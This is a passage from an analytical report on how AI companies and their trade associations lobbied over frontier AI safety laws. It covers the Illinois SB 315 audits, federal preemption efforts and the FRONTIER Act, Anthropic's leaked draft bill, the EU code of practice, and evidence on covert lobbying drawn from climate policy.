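How far TechNet is right depends on which part of Section 10 the auditor is checking. An auditor can look up dates to check whether a developer published a change to its framework within 30 days. Checking whether the developer ran the tests it promised takes some technical knowledge, but there should be records. Misleading statements are harder to judge. If a developer writes that its new model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, an auditor would need to know a fair amount about what the model can do to decide whether this is misleading. That comes close to the evaluation that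 NYU Stern says the law doesn't require. The exception for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith makes the task easier, and the auditor only has to describe whether the developer has "substantially complied". So part of the audit is subjective, though probably a small part.

Vague frameworks would make the audits more subjective. NYU Stern itself points out that some developers make commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which nobody can meaningfully audit. Precise commitments make an audit more objective but also easier to fail, so the audits may push some developers towards weaker commitments. To counter this, the state would have to specify what a framework should contain in more detail than the law's list of ten topics. NYU Stern recommends that other states set such standards.

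NetChoice took the complaint about subjectivity furthest, and some of what it told the House was wrong. It said auditors couldn't assess compliance with a ban on releasing models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, but Section 10, the part they audit, contains no such ban. It also criticized a definition of "child safety risk" that isn't among the bill's definitions. The House didn't amend the bill, so a later change to the text can't explain these errors. NetChoice may have written the passage for one of the session's child protection bills. Its letter to Pritzker a week later left out the whole section on vague definitions.

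### Startups and the three-state model

The American Innovators Network objected partly because of the cost to startups, which Jeremy Kudon said would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists. NetChoice also predicted "disproportionate harm" to smaller companies.

The audit requirement covers only companies that have trained a frontier model and have more than $500 million in revenue, which answers most of the concern about startups. Kudon told Schweikert that $500 million "is actually not that much money" in a fast-growing industry. That may be true, but a company that meets both conditions isn't a startup in any ordinary sense.

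Many startups adapt open models that others have released, for instance for lawyers or doctors. Kudon said this kind of innovation was "going to potentially go away", according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026). The final text defines a frontier model by the computing power used in its original training plus any later fine-tuning, so a startup that slightly modified a very large open model might count as having trained a frontier model. The 11 May text excluded such startups more clearly, because it counted only the computing power that the developer itself had used.

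Even on the worst reading, though, a small company caught in this way would mainly have to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report with basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses. It wouldn't need an audit or a framework. These duties would be a nuisance, but they probably wouldn't stop companies from adapting open models. A clearer definition would have removed the problem without changing the audit requirement.

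NetChoice also warned that AI development would leave Illinois for friendlier states. The audits are unlikely to cause this, because the law's definitions don't depend on where a developer is based or trains its models. To avoid the law, a company would presumably have to stop offering its models in Illinois, which would cost it far more than an audit.

Kudon also objected that Illinois had broken with a plan for three states to follow the same framework. He was right that the audits were new. After the signing, he told Reed (2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, 'picks winners'*) that everything else in the law was "defensible" and close to California's SB 53. But the states' laws already differed before Illinois acted. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours, as Illinois now does. The audit requirement also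 doesn't conflict with either of the other laws, so a developer can use much the same framework in all three states and pay to have it audited for Illinois.

### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

Like the associations, OpenAI wanted state laws to match, but it backed the bill. Its head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the United States should ultimately have national standards, but that without federal action the laws in Illinois, California and New York were helping to create "a de facto nationwide approach". OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

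Under this approach, states act before Congress does, whereas ordinary preemption starts with Congress. A developer offers the same model across the country, so it has little reason to follow a safety framework only for its customers in Illinois. A rule that a few large states share therefore soon works like a national one. The developer avoids satisfying fifty different laws, and Congress gets a tested set of rules it could adopt.

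The problem with matching state laws is that the strictest state can set the standard for everyone. A developer that must be audited to operate in Illinois will be audited even if California doesn't require it. Kudon objected to the one provision that didn't match, so his position follows more directly from the idea of matching laws than OpenAI's does. OpenAI must either have thought the audits acceptable in themselves or have wanted a law in a third state badly enough to accept them.

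Illinois also made its audits harder to replace with a federal standard. All three states let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that only Illinois requires that standard to include audits at least as rigorous as its own. A federal law without audits would therefore leave the Illinois audits in place unless it overrode state law. For a company that expects Congress to copy the states, what the Illinois law requires therefore matters more than how many states have such laws.

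### Who actually disagreed with whom?

The objections came from six associations, but OpenAI and Anthropic probably belonged to only one of them.

| Association | What it did | Date | OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | raised concerns about the audits | 20 May | probably members |
| Consumer Technology Association | asked Illinois to wait for results from other states | 22 May | not known to be members |
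| NetChoice | asked for the audits to be removed, then for a veto | 26 May, 2 June | not known to be members |
| CCIA | asked for a veto and a study | 5 June | not known to be members |
| Chamber of Progress | opposed the bill | – | not known to be members |
| American Innovators Network | objected to the audits | May to July | coalition of small companies |

TechNet is therefore probably the real case of an association diverging from its own members. It was also the mildest critic, since it isn't known to have opposed the whole bill or asked for a veto. That is roughly what one would expect if its members disagreed, because it could raise a doubt that Google or Amazon might share without telling legislators to reject a bill that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. But the staff may instead have applied a general preference for national standards without consulting members, which is quite plausible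 given how quickly the bill moved.

OpenAI and Anthropic had little need to win the argument inside TechNet, because they had their own lobbyists in Springfield and had taken part in the negotiations before the text became public.

The simplest explanation for the opposition from CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress is that they represent companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic, which have included Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon aren't known to have taken public positions of their own on SB 315. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only large developers known to have backed the bill, although Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) describes it as having "the backing of AI companies".

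The associations' letters are weak evidence of what their members thought. Google's later objection in Massachusetts resembles CCIA's in Illinois, but it concerned a much more demanding requirement. NetChoice added a footnote to both its letters saying its views "do not necessarily represent the views of NetChoice members". The footnote lets members benefit from the opposition without having to defend it, but it also means that a legislator can't hold Meta or Google to anything NetChoice wrote.

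### What the unanimous vote says about influence

The associations failed to stop the bill or remove the audits, and after the Senate vote, no House member voted against it. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, had complained that his neighbour could be an auditor, but he signed on as a chief co-sponsor on 27 May, a week after Linero had been echoing his criticism.

The survival of the audits is more informative than the size of the vote, which is weak evidence by itself because state legislatures pass many bills by lopsided margins once the leaders of both parties agree. Legislators in California and New York dropped the audits when no leading developer was publicly asking to keep them. Illinois legislators kept them in a bill that two leading developers supported. An association will find it much harder to tell legislators that compliance is impossible when the companies that would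 be audited say they can accept the audits.

The associations may also have lost because they acted late, however. The Consumer Technology Association wrote to the bill's Senate sponsor the day after the Senate passed it, and NetChoice submitted its testimony on the day of the House committee's vote. CCIA and NetChoice asked for vetoes after Pritzker had said he intended to sign. Those letters had so little chance of success that they may have been meant mainly for the associations' own members. Another possible reason is that Illinois had two earlier laws to copy, which left little to argue about except the audits, and the amendments had addressed some of the doubts about those.

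It is also unclear whether the endorsements caused the bill's success. Edly-Allen had already dropped a stricter bill in favor of one negotiated with the industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have endorsed SB 315 partly because it was acceptable to them and likely to pass. In that case, they influenced the bill earlier, when legislators were deciding what to put in it. Schweikert credits Anthropic and others, but none of the six associations, with shaping the later amendments.

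## Do firms and associations also differ in Washington and Brussels?

In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed with TechNet about what a safety law should contain. Congress has focused more on whether states should be free to pass such laws at all, and most AI companies and their associations roughly agree on that question. They therefore have less to disagree about in Washington, though that may change once someone drafts a replacement for the state laws.

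### Why preemption unites companies that disagree about safety

Federal preemption of state laws can appeal both to companies that want strict safety rules and to companies that want none. Suppose a company pays $5 million to comply with one state's rules, and another $1 million for each additional state whose rules differ. If ten states pass different laws, it pays $14 million. A single national law as strict as the first state's would save it $9 million, and even one that cost twice as much to follow would save it $4 million.

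Preemption also appeals to members that will never train a frontier model. CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Very few of those laws regulate frontier safety. A payments company has no reason to care about audits of frontier developers, but it may care a lot about a state law on automated decisions. This makes preemption unusually easy for an association's members to agree on.

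Wagener estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which he attributes to faster adoption of AI. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as he assumes, the saving would fall to roughly $320 billion. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what frontier safety laws cost.

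The agreement on preemption partly postpones the harder question of what federal law should require. A company that wants audits can hope that Congress will require them nationally, while one that dislikes audits can hope that it won't. How long both can keep hoping depends on the kind of preemption. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes a moratorium, which only pauses states' authority, from preemption, which replaces state law with federal law. It prefers the Clean Air Act's approach, in which federal standards set a baseline and states can go further. People in the AI debate call this "floor" preemption.

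| | Does Congress set a standard? | What happens to a stricter state law? |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | not necessarily | paused until the moratorium ends |
| Full preemption | usually | overridden |
| Floor preemption | yes | survives |

### The 99 to 1 vote

The first serious attempt was a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, which House Republicans put into a budget bill in 2025. Senator Ted Cruz led the effort to keep a version of it in the Senate. NetChoice and the US Chamber of Commerce supported it. The Financial Times reported that June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to pass it.

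Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the moratorium as too blunt. He objected to stopping the states before Congress had acted, but not to preemption as such. He proposed a federal transparency standard, which he thought could then supersede state laws.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from the bill. Preemption had more support than that margin suggests. Talks over a shorter moratorium had collapsed, and once it was clear that the provision would lose, senators who wanted preemption in some other form had no reason to vote to keep it. Even Cruz voted to remove it.

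In December 2025 a coalition of tech companies, backed by the White House's AI chief, tried again to win preemption, this time by attaching it to a defence bill that Congress had to pass. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). On 11 December President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the associations still needed Congress.

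### Who put their names to Senator Cruz's package

Trade associations do much of the public lobbying, as the Senate Commerce Committee's list of 25 supporters of Cruz's AI framework and his SANDBOX Act shows. About ten are trade associations or industry coalitions, including TechNet, ITI, NetChoice, SIIA and the US Chamber of Commerce. About eight are campaign groups and think tanks, such as Americans for Tax Reform. Only six are individual companies: Meta, Microsoft, Dell, the chip designer Arm, the software company Moveworks and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The remaining supporter is Carnegie Mellon University.

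OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and CCIA aren't on the list, but their absence isn't strong evidence of opposition. The SANDBOX Act offers relief from federal rules, and frontier developers had little to gain from that because hardly any such rules applied to training a frontier model. Companies that sell AI in heavily regulated fields are the most likely to want relief, and the Coalition for Health AI's presence on the list fits this explanation. CCIA's absence doesn't suggest that it opposes Cruz's general aims either, since it independently argues for preemption.

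The list contains no case of a company contradicting its association, but it includes several associations supporting something that some of their largest members did not. Google and Amazon got whatever benefit the lobbying produced without signing anything.

### The FRONTIER Act

Cruz's package mostly offered relief from rules. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to write the federal safety standard that the moratorium had lacked. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft that would impose duties on frontier developers and preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

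The draft's preemption drew objections from both sides. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texan, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that its sweeping preemption made it worse than nothing.

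After seven weeks of comments, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the state laws, and then adds duties in tiers. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives the main ones:

- All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents.
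- Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for an annual compliance audit. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.
- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending, must also hire an independent verification organisation that the Commerce Department has licensed. It judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.
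- The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

The bill is stricter than the Illinois law in most respects. A verification organisation would have to decide whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, which an Illinois auditor doesn't do. Breaking the reporting, audit or verification rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a month could cost $30 million, ten times the Illinois maximum for a repeat violation. Defying an order to suspend a model could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also treat a developer with $100 million in revenue as large if it had spent enough on AI, even though that revenue is below the Illinois threshold.

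The definition of acceptable risk is a weak point. A developer meets the standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a verifier that estimated the benefits generously could accept a large risk.

In exchange, the July text would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. States would have kept their laws on child protection and on how organisations use AI.

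Trahan's office then published praise from nine organisations in *What They're Saying*, including Encode, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Charlie Bullock, who had thought the June draft would do more harm than good, now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Several of the others still had reservations. AVERI, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that isn't among the nine, objected in *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure* to the preemption clause and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

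Broadband Breakfast points out that CCIA wasn't among the nine, but neither was any other trade association or any AI developer. A congressional office picks the quotations for a release like this, and Trahan's office seems to have wanted safety groups and policy experts. CCIA's absence is therefore very weak evidence of opposition.

On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version with floor preemption, under which state laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive. Trahan hadn't released the full text by the end of the month, so it isn't clear how anyone would decide which of two laws is more protective. Deadlines for reporting incidents are easy to rank, but an annual audit is much harder to rank against an evaluation of different risks.

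The change removes the promise of a single national rulebook, which was the main thing holding the preemption coalition together. Under the July version, a company that disliked audits would have had to accept them nationally, but it would have had only one set of rules to follow. Under the floor version, it would face the national audits and also have to keep track of laws in fifty states. For that company, the floor may well be worse than no federal law. Anthropic, which supports the stricter Massachusetts bill, has less to fear from it. If the next Congress takes up the floor version, a split between developers and their associations looks much more likely than it did over the moratorium.

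The bill would also put expert reviews under federal control, which is what OpenAI wanted when it objected to the Massachusetts evaluations. OpenAI's position on the verification requirement would therefore be a good test of that objection.

None of this is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Trahan and Obernolte would have to reintroduce theirs in a House that Democrats will control.

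### The calls for regulation in September 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, asked for more government oversight (Associated Press, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, ABC News, 2026). *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned about safety that month. President Trump led the opposition and dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy".

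TechNet, CCIA, ITI and NetChoice aren't known to have joined or opposed these calls. One reason may be that an association needs access to whoever is in power. In March, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, welcomed the White House's plan for a "minimally burdensome national standard", while warning that an overly restrictive approach might end up in court. Siding with Altman and Amodei six months later would have put CCIA at odds with the administration it depended on for preemption. An association also has to consult more people than a chief executive does, and most of its members would gain nothing from the dispute.

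The silence isn't strictly a divergence, because the executives were asking for oversight in general and there was no text on which to compare positions. Anthropic did have a text, and it caused the company more trouble than any association did.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had been showing to congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed the draft was real and said it reflected a policy framework the company had promoted since June.

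The draft had much in common with the FRONTIER Act. Independent evaluators would periodically assess frontier models and would have to report any imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The threshold for catastrophe was nearly the same, at about 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The important differences were in who could evaluate a model and how the government could stop one.

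| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | need a licence from Commerce | only have to register with Commerce |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce can issue an order, which the developer can then challenge | government must first show a court that the risk is imminent |
| State laws | no new state duties on transparency, audits or incident reports | overrides some state laws |

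Licensing would let Commerce refuse or remove an evaluator that was incompetent or too close to the industry, whereas a register mainly lets the government know who the evaluators are. The difference over stopping a model could matter even more in an emergency, such as when an evaluator finds that a model on public sale can help someone make a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce could suspend the model for up to 45 days and justify the decision afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until government lawyers had persuaded a judge to stop it.

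Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second criticism partly applies to the FRONTIER Act too, because its emergency order would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the FRONTIER Act would still let the government act more quickly than Anthropic's draft would.

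Anthropic said the wording on state laws in its draft bill was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to become law.

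Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, wasn't persuaded by this. He accepted that nobody circulates their ideal bill, but argued that legislators still learn from a draft what its author is asking for and would settle for. This seems right, especially given the timing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic was still offering the draft in September. By then two members of Congress from different parties had already introduced a stronger bill, so Anthropic can't easily claim it was proposing the most that Congress might accept.

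Commercial interest is one explanation. Anthropic would bear the cost of a suspension, and a court hearing beforehand protects it from a mistaken or politically motivated order. Amodei gave another explanation in December, after offices had asked for legislative language. He said that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone beyond what it was meant to do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). This is quite plausible, though also convenient for a chief executive to say after a backlash. A large company's lobbyists have discretion, as an association's staff do, and their draft may not match what the company's leaders say in public.

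The comparison with Massachusetts also makes it harder to say that Anthropic is strict in the states and soft in Washington. The Massachusetts bill gives the state no power to halt a model, while Anthropic's federal draft would have given the government that power but set a high bar for using it. The draft was weak mainly in comparison with the FRONTIER Act, and because it would have overridden some state laws while offering less in return.

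### What European businesses told the Commission

In 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission ran a public consultation on how to regulate AI, in which a large number of companies and associations answered the same questions. The United States has no comparable set of answers. In *AI regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024) used the European answers to compare what different kinds of organisation wanted.

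The consultation drew 1,216 responses. Tallberg and colleagues removed those from unidentified respondents, private citizens and organisations outside the EU, which left 505. Foreign companies and associations with an office in the EU could stay in the sample. Of the 505 responses, 201 came from businesses or business associations, and about a quarter of these were from the technology sector.

Each organisation rated, from 1 to 5, how worried it was about six possible harms from AI and how important it considered six kinds of mandatory requirement, such as human oversight, record-keeping and clear liability rules. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of six answers and used regressions to estimate the typical score for each kind of organisation.

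| | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, but they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology businesses scored 4.06 on requirements and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be chance. Businesses also wanted less regulation in countries with a stronger commercial AI industry, with their predicted score falling from about 4.4 where the industry was weakest to 4.1 where it was strongest.

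Tallberg and colleagues checked whether they had been right to group companies with associations. Companies were somewhat less concerned about AI than associations were, but the two had similar views on regulation. If associations generally exaggerated their members' opposition, one would expect them to show less support for regulation than companies did, but they didn't.

This is evidence against the simple idea that associations are always more hostile to regulation than their members, but it is not very strong because it compares averages. Suppose one association scores 3 and its members score 5, while another scores 5 and its members score 3. Companies and associations would both average 4, even though every member differed from its association by two points. Ruling this out would require comparing each association with its own members.

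The questions were also general, and an association can rate human oversight as very important yet oppose a particular clause that requires it. In the written part of its response, CCIA's European branch warned that strict liability for AI would have a "chilling effect on innovation". DigitalEurope, a digital industry association, asked the EU to avoid "burdensome requirements" for companies serving global markets. In 2020 few people were thinking about rules for frontier models, and the questionnaire did not cover them.

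### OpenAI's lobbying papers

OpenAI's dealings with Brussels became public in June 2023, when TIME published documents it had obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests. Tallberg and colleagues cite the story as an example of businesses lobbying for lighter rules while calling for regulation in public. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 wasn't high-risk in itself, even though someone could use it for high-risk purposes. High-risk systems faced the Act's heaviest duties.

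The disclosure was embarrassing because Altman had just asked the US Senate to regulate AI. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a company can think that the government should license the most powerful models, as Altman proposed, and also that a model shouldn't count as high-risk merely because it has many uses. The paper was also eight months older than the testimony. But people who heard only the testimony would have been misled about what OpenAI wanted from the one government then writing a comprehensive AI law, and OpenAI created that impression without help from any association.

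Other companies objected openly. In June 2023, about 150 business executives signed a letter calling for laxer rules and warning that Europe might otherwise fall behind in technology.

### The code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply in August 2025. To help developers comply, the Commission had experts write a code of practice. Signing was voluntary, but a developer that didn't sign would have to show compliance another way.

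The US Chamber of Commerce criticized the code while it was still a draft. Heather (2025), in *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, told a House subcommittee on the Chamber's behalf that the code would expose trade secrets, that the EU's AI Office had no robust security for the sensitive data it would collect, and that some of the code's duties went beyond the Act. He expected the code to become the benchmark for compliance even for companies that didn't sign it.

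Heather also complained that the burden would be hard on small companies, and then that the draft gave them lighter duties, which he feared would favour European firms over American ones. TechNet, CCIA and CalChamber made a similar pair of complaints about the California bills. In Europe there is an extra motive for the second complaint, since most of the large developers are American.

The Commission published the final code in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, which was also one of Heather's objections to the draft.

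CCIA's European branch called the final code a disproportionate burden on AI developers. Google and Amazon, which were both CCIA members in 2021, signed it anyway. When Google's Kent Walker announced the decision to sign, he also warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development of AI, so Google seems to have agreed with CCIA that the code was burdensome but concluded that refusing would be worse. In Illinois, an association also rejected what its members accepted, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed that bill when they could have stayed quiet. In Europe, the law already applied and companies were only choosing how to comply with it.

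Signing the code could also help firms in other jurisdictions. A few weeks later, OpenAI asked California to treat signatories as complying with the state's own rules.

CCIA's European branch also wanted more time, and in June 2025 it called for a pause in applying the Act because important guidance was still missing with only weeks to go. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. Those duties are largely separate from the ones in the code, so a developer could sign the code and support the delay without inconsistency.

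### How far the state pattern holds

The federal and European cases suggest that Illinois was unusual because OpenAI and Anthropic had a finished bill to respond to, one they had helped negotiate. Supporting it was enough to separate them from TechNet. In Washington, the associations have mainly campaigned for preemption, which leaves a company free to support almost any federal safety rule. It would take a vote on a specific federal standard to find out which members sincerely support such rules.

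It also seems less safe to assume that developers want stricter regulation than their associations do. Amodei's opposition to the moratorium that NetChoice and the US Chamber wanted fits that assumption, but Meta's refusal to sign the European code and OpenAI's 2022 paper do not. Anthropic's draft is the hardest case to reconcile with it, because Anthropic had supported the strictest state bills but asked Congress for less regulation than two members of Congress had already proposed.

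## Do firms use associations to oppose rules they support in public?

A company could publicly praise a safety bill while its trade association works to defeat it. The company would get credit for being responsible and might still avoid the regulation. Critics accused oil companies of doing this over climate policy, and some now suspect AI companies of it. This would be a form of covert lobbying, in which a company lobbies through another body to hide its own part.

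### What the accusation requires

The accusation combines four claims:

- The company publicly supports a rule.
- Its association opposes the same version of the rule.
- The company wanted that opposition and helped bring it about.
- The company concealed its part.

Letters and testimony are enough to check the first two claims. The other two concern conversations inside the association, which outsiders rarely see.

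Suppose a company issues a statement supporting a bill that requires audits, and its association then writes to legislators attacking the audits. The company's lobbyist may have asked for the letter. But the company may also have argued for the bill and lost to other members, or it may have taken no part because it was relying on its own lobbyists. Or it may support audits in principle but think this bill starts them too soon, which is the association's objection in the letter. Legislators receive the same statement and letter in all four cases.

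Different parts of a company may also take different positions. Dominic Gogol of the We Mean Business Coalition, which promotes climate action by companies, says that a company's lobbyists and tax staff may never have heard of a climate target that its board has approved (quoted in Meager 2024, *US companies remain with associations despite divergence on climate*). If those lobbyists also deal with the trade association, they could help it fight a rule that their chief executive sincerely supports. Dario Amodei gave a similar explanation for Anthropic's draft federal bill, saying that his team had gone beyond what the text was meant to do.

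### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

| Evidence | Company steered the association | Company lost the argument | Company took no part | Company backed the aim but not the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and minutes | company asks for opposition | company argues for the bill | little or nothing from the company | company asks for amendments |
| Private requests to legislators | match the association's objections | match its public support | match its public support | match some of the objections |
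| Open dissent | unlikely, or vague | likely if the company cares enough | possible | partial |
| Company joins or leaves | association's position moves with it | little change | no change | small change |

Internal documents would be the best evidence, but they usually become public only through leaks and lawsuits. Freedom of information requests can reveal what a company told officials, though not what it told its association.

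A company that chairs the association's policy committee or pays the association the most could probably have stopped a letter it disliked, so it is less likely to have lost an internal argument. That doesn't show that it asked for the letter. Shared lobbyists are weaker evidence. Someone who works for both a company and its association can easily coordinate the two, but lobbyists often have several clients and may keep their work for each one separate.

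Open dissent is stronger evidence because it can hurt the association's case. A company that secretly wants a bill to fail takes a risk by testifying for it, so it should be less likely to testify than other companies. As an invented example, suppose a legislator starts out thinking there is a 25 percent chance that a company steered its association against a bill. If a company that had done so would testify for the bill 20 percent of the time, and any other company 60 percent of the time, then hearing it testify for the bill should lower her estimate to 10 percent.

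Changes in membership could provide something like an experiment. If an association began opposing audits soon after a company joined, and stopped soon after the company left, the company probably had some influence. But the bill may also have changed in that time, so one such case would be weak evidence.

### Climate lobbying through associations

Researchers have studied this question most closely in climate policy. *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025), by the think tank InfluenceMap, compares nearly 200 of the largest European companies with 80 industry associations. InfluenceMap judged whether each one's public statements and submissions to governments fit scientific advice on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of companies that fully fit this advice rose from 3 to 23 percent, while the share of associations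 that did so rose from 2 to 12 percent. The share of companies that opposed climate policies fell from 34 to 13 percent over the same period.

InfluenceMap links the gap to a "lowest common denominator" effect, in which associations represent the few members that object most strongly. If 13 percent of companies oppose a policy and an association has ten members chosen at random, there is about a 75 percent chance that at least one of them opposes it. An association that let any member block its support would therefore back such policies far less often than its members do, even if all of them meant what they said in public.

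The comparison also doesn't match each association with its own members. Some associations have thousands of smaller members, whose views may differ from those of the 200 companies.

InfluenceMap has made the accusation more directly against individual companies. Truthout reports that one InfluenceMap ranking gave Shell a D and BP an E+ for covertly obstructing climate policy while publicly supporting climate action. But the ranking counts a company's association memberships, so an association's actions can lower its members' grades. That is reasonable for investors who think companies should answer for the groups they fund. However, the grade can't show that BP steered its associations, because it already counts their positions against BP.

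Associations can hide a company's part in opposing a rule. Downie and Brulle (2023) found that US trade associations engaged on climate change spent $729 million on lobbying and $2.2 billion on advertising and promotion from 2008 to 2018. Not all of the advertising was about climate policy, but lobbying reports alone would leave out about three quarters of the combined total. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Business Lobby Group Pushes Oil and Gas Industry Agenda on Climate* adds that nobody can directly connect such spending to the companies whose dues paid for it.

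Companies can also be vague in their own lobbying reports, which don't have to state the company's position. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (Leippold, Sautner and Yu, 2024) analyzed 257,691 reports that publicly listed US companies or their lobbyists had filed since 2001. About 10 percent dealt with climate, judging by keywords or the bills they listed. The paper inferred companies' positions from political donations. It classified a company's climate lobbying as anti-climate if the company's executives gave at least 75 percent of their donations to Republicans, and as pro-climate if they gave that much to Democrats. Where the executives' donations didn't indicate a position, it used the lobbyists' donations.

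Companies became less explicit about climate in their lobbying reports. Before 2010, over 80 percent of reports on climate lobbying used climate keywords, but by the end of 2022 fewer than 35 percent did. The rest mostly gave a bill number, such as "H.R.5376". A keyword search identified 63 percent of ExxonMobil's anti-climate spending in 2009 but only 18 percent in 2022.

Leippold and colleagues call this camouflage, which may be too strong a word. The main climate bill of 2009 was the American Clean Energy and Security Act, while the main one of 2022 was the Inflation Reduction Act, whose title doesn't mention energy or climate. A lobbyist who copied down the title of each bill would have looked more secretive in 2022. Donations are also a rough guide to what a company wants, since a company run by Republicans may lobby for a clean energy subsidy.

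The study uses the companies' own reports, so it contains little information about what associations did for them. Even so, HKU Business School's *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, a summary of the research, treats lobbying through trade associations as part of a "disconnect" between what companies tell the public and what they lobby for. But pooling money through an association is ordinary, and it is deceptive only if the company claims to want the opposite of what the association lobbies for.

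The Business Roundtable, an association of large US companies, shows how hard it is to distinguish hypocrisy from support for a rule's aim but not its text. Leippold and colleagues cite it as a group that publicly supported the fight against climate change while quietly lobbying against stricter regulation. When the US financial regulator required companies to report on climate, the Roundtable told Meager that its members were committed to combating climate change but that the breadth of this rule was "counterproductive". Its record on other climate rules would be better evidence of its position, because an organisation that supports the aim should eventually support a specific rule.

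### How investors react to hidden political spending

Companies have little reason to risk covert political activity unless it benefits them. Two studies of leaks tested whether investors think it does. Both were event studies, which compare the change in a company's share price after some news with the change predicted from the wider market's movement. The difference is called the "abnormal return".

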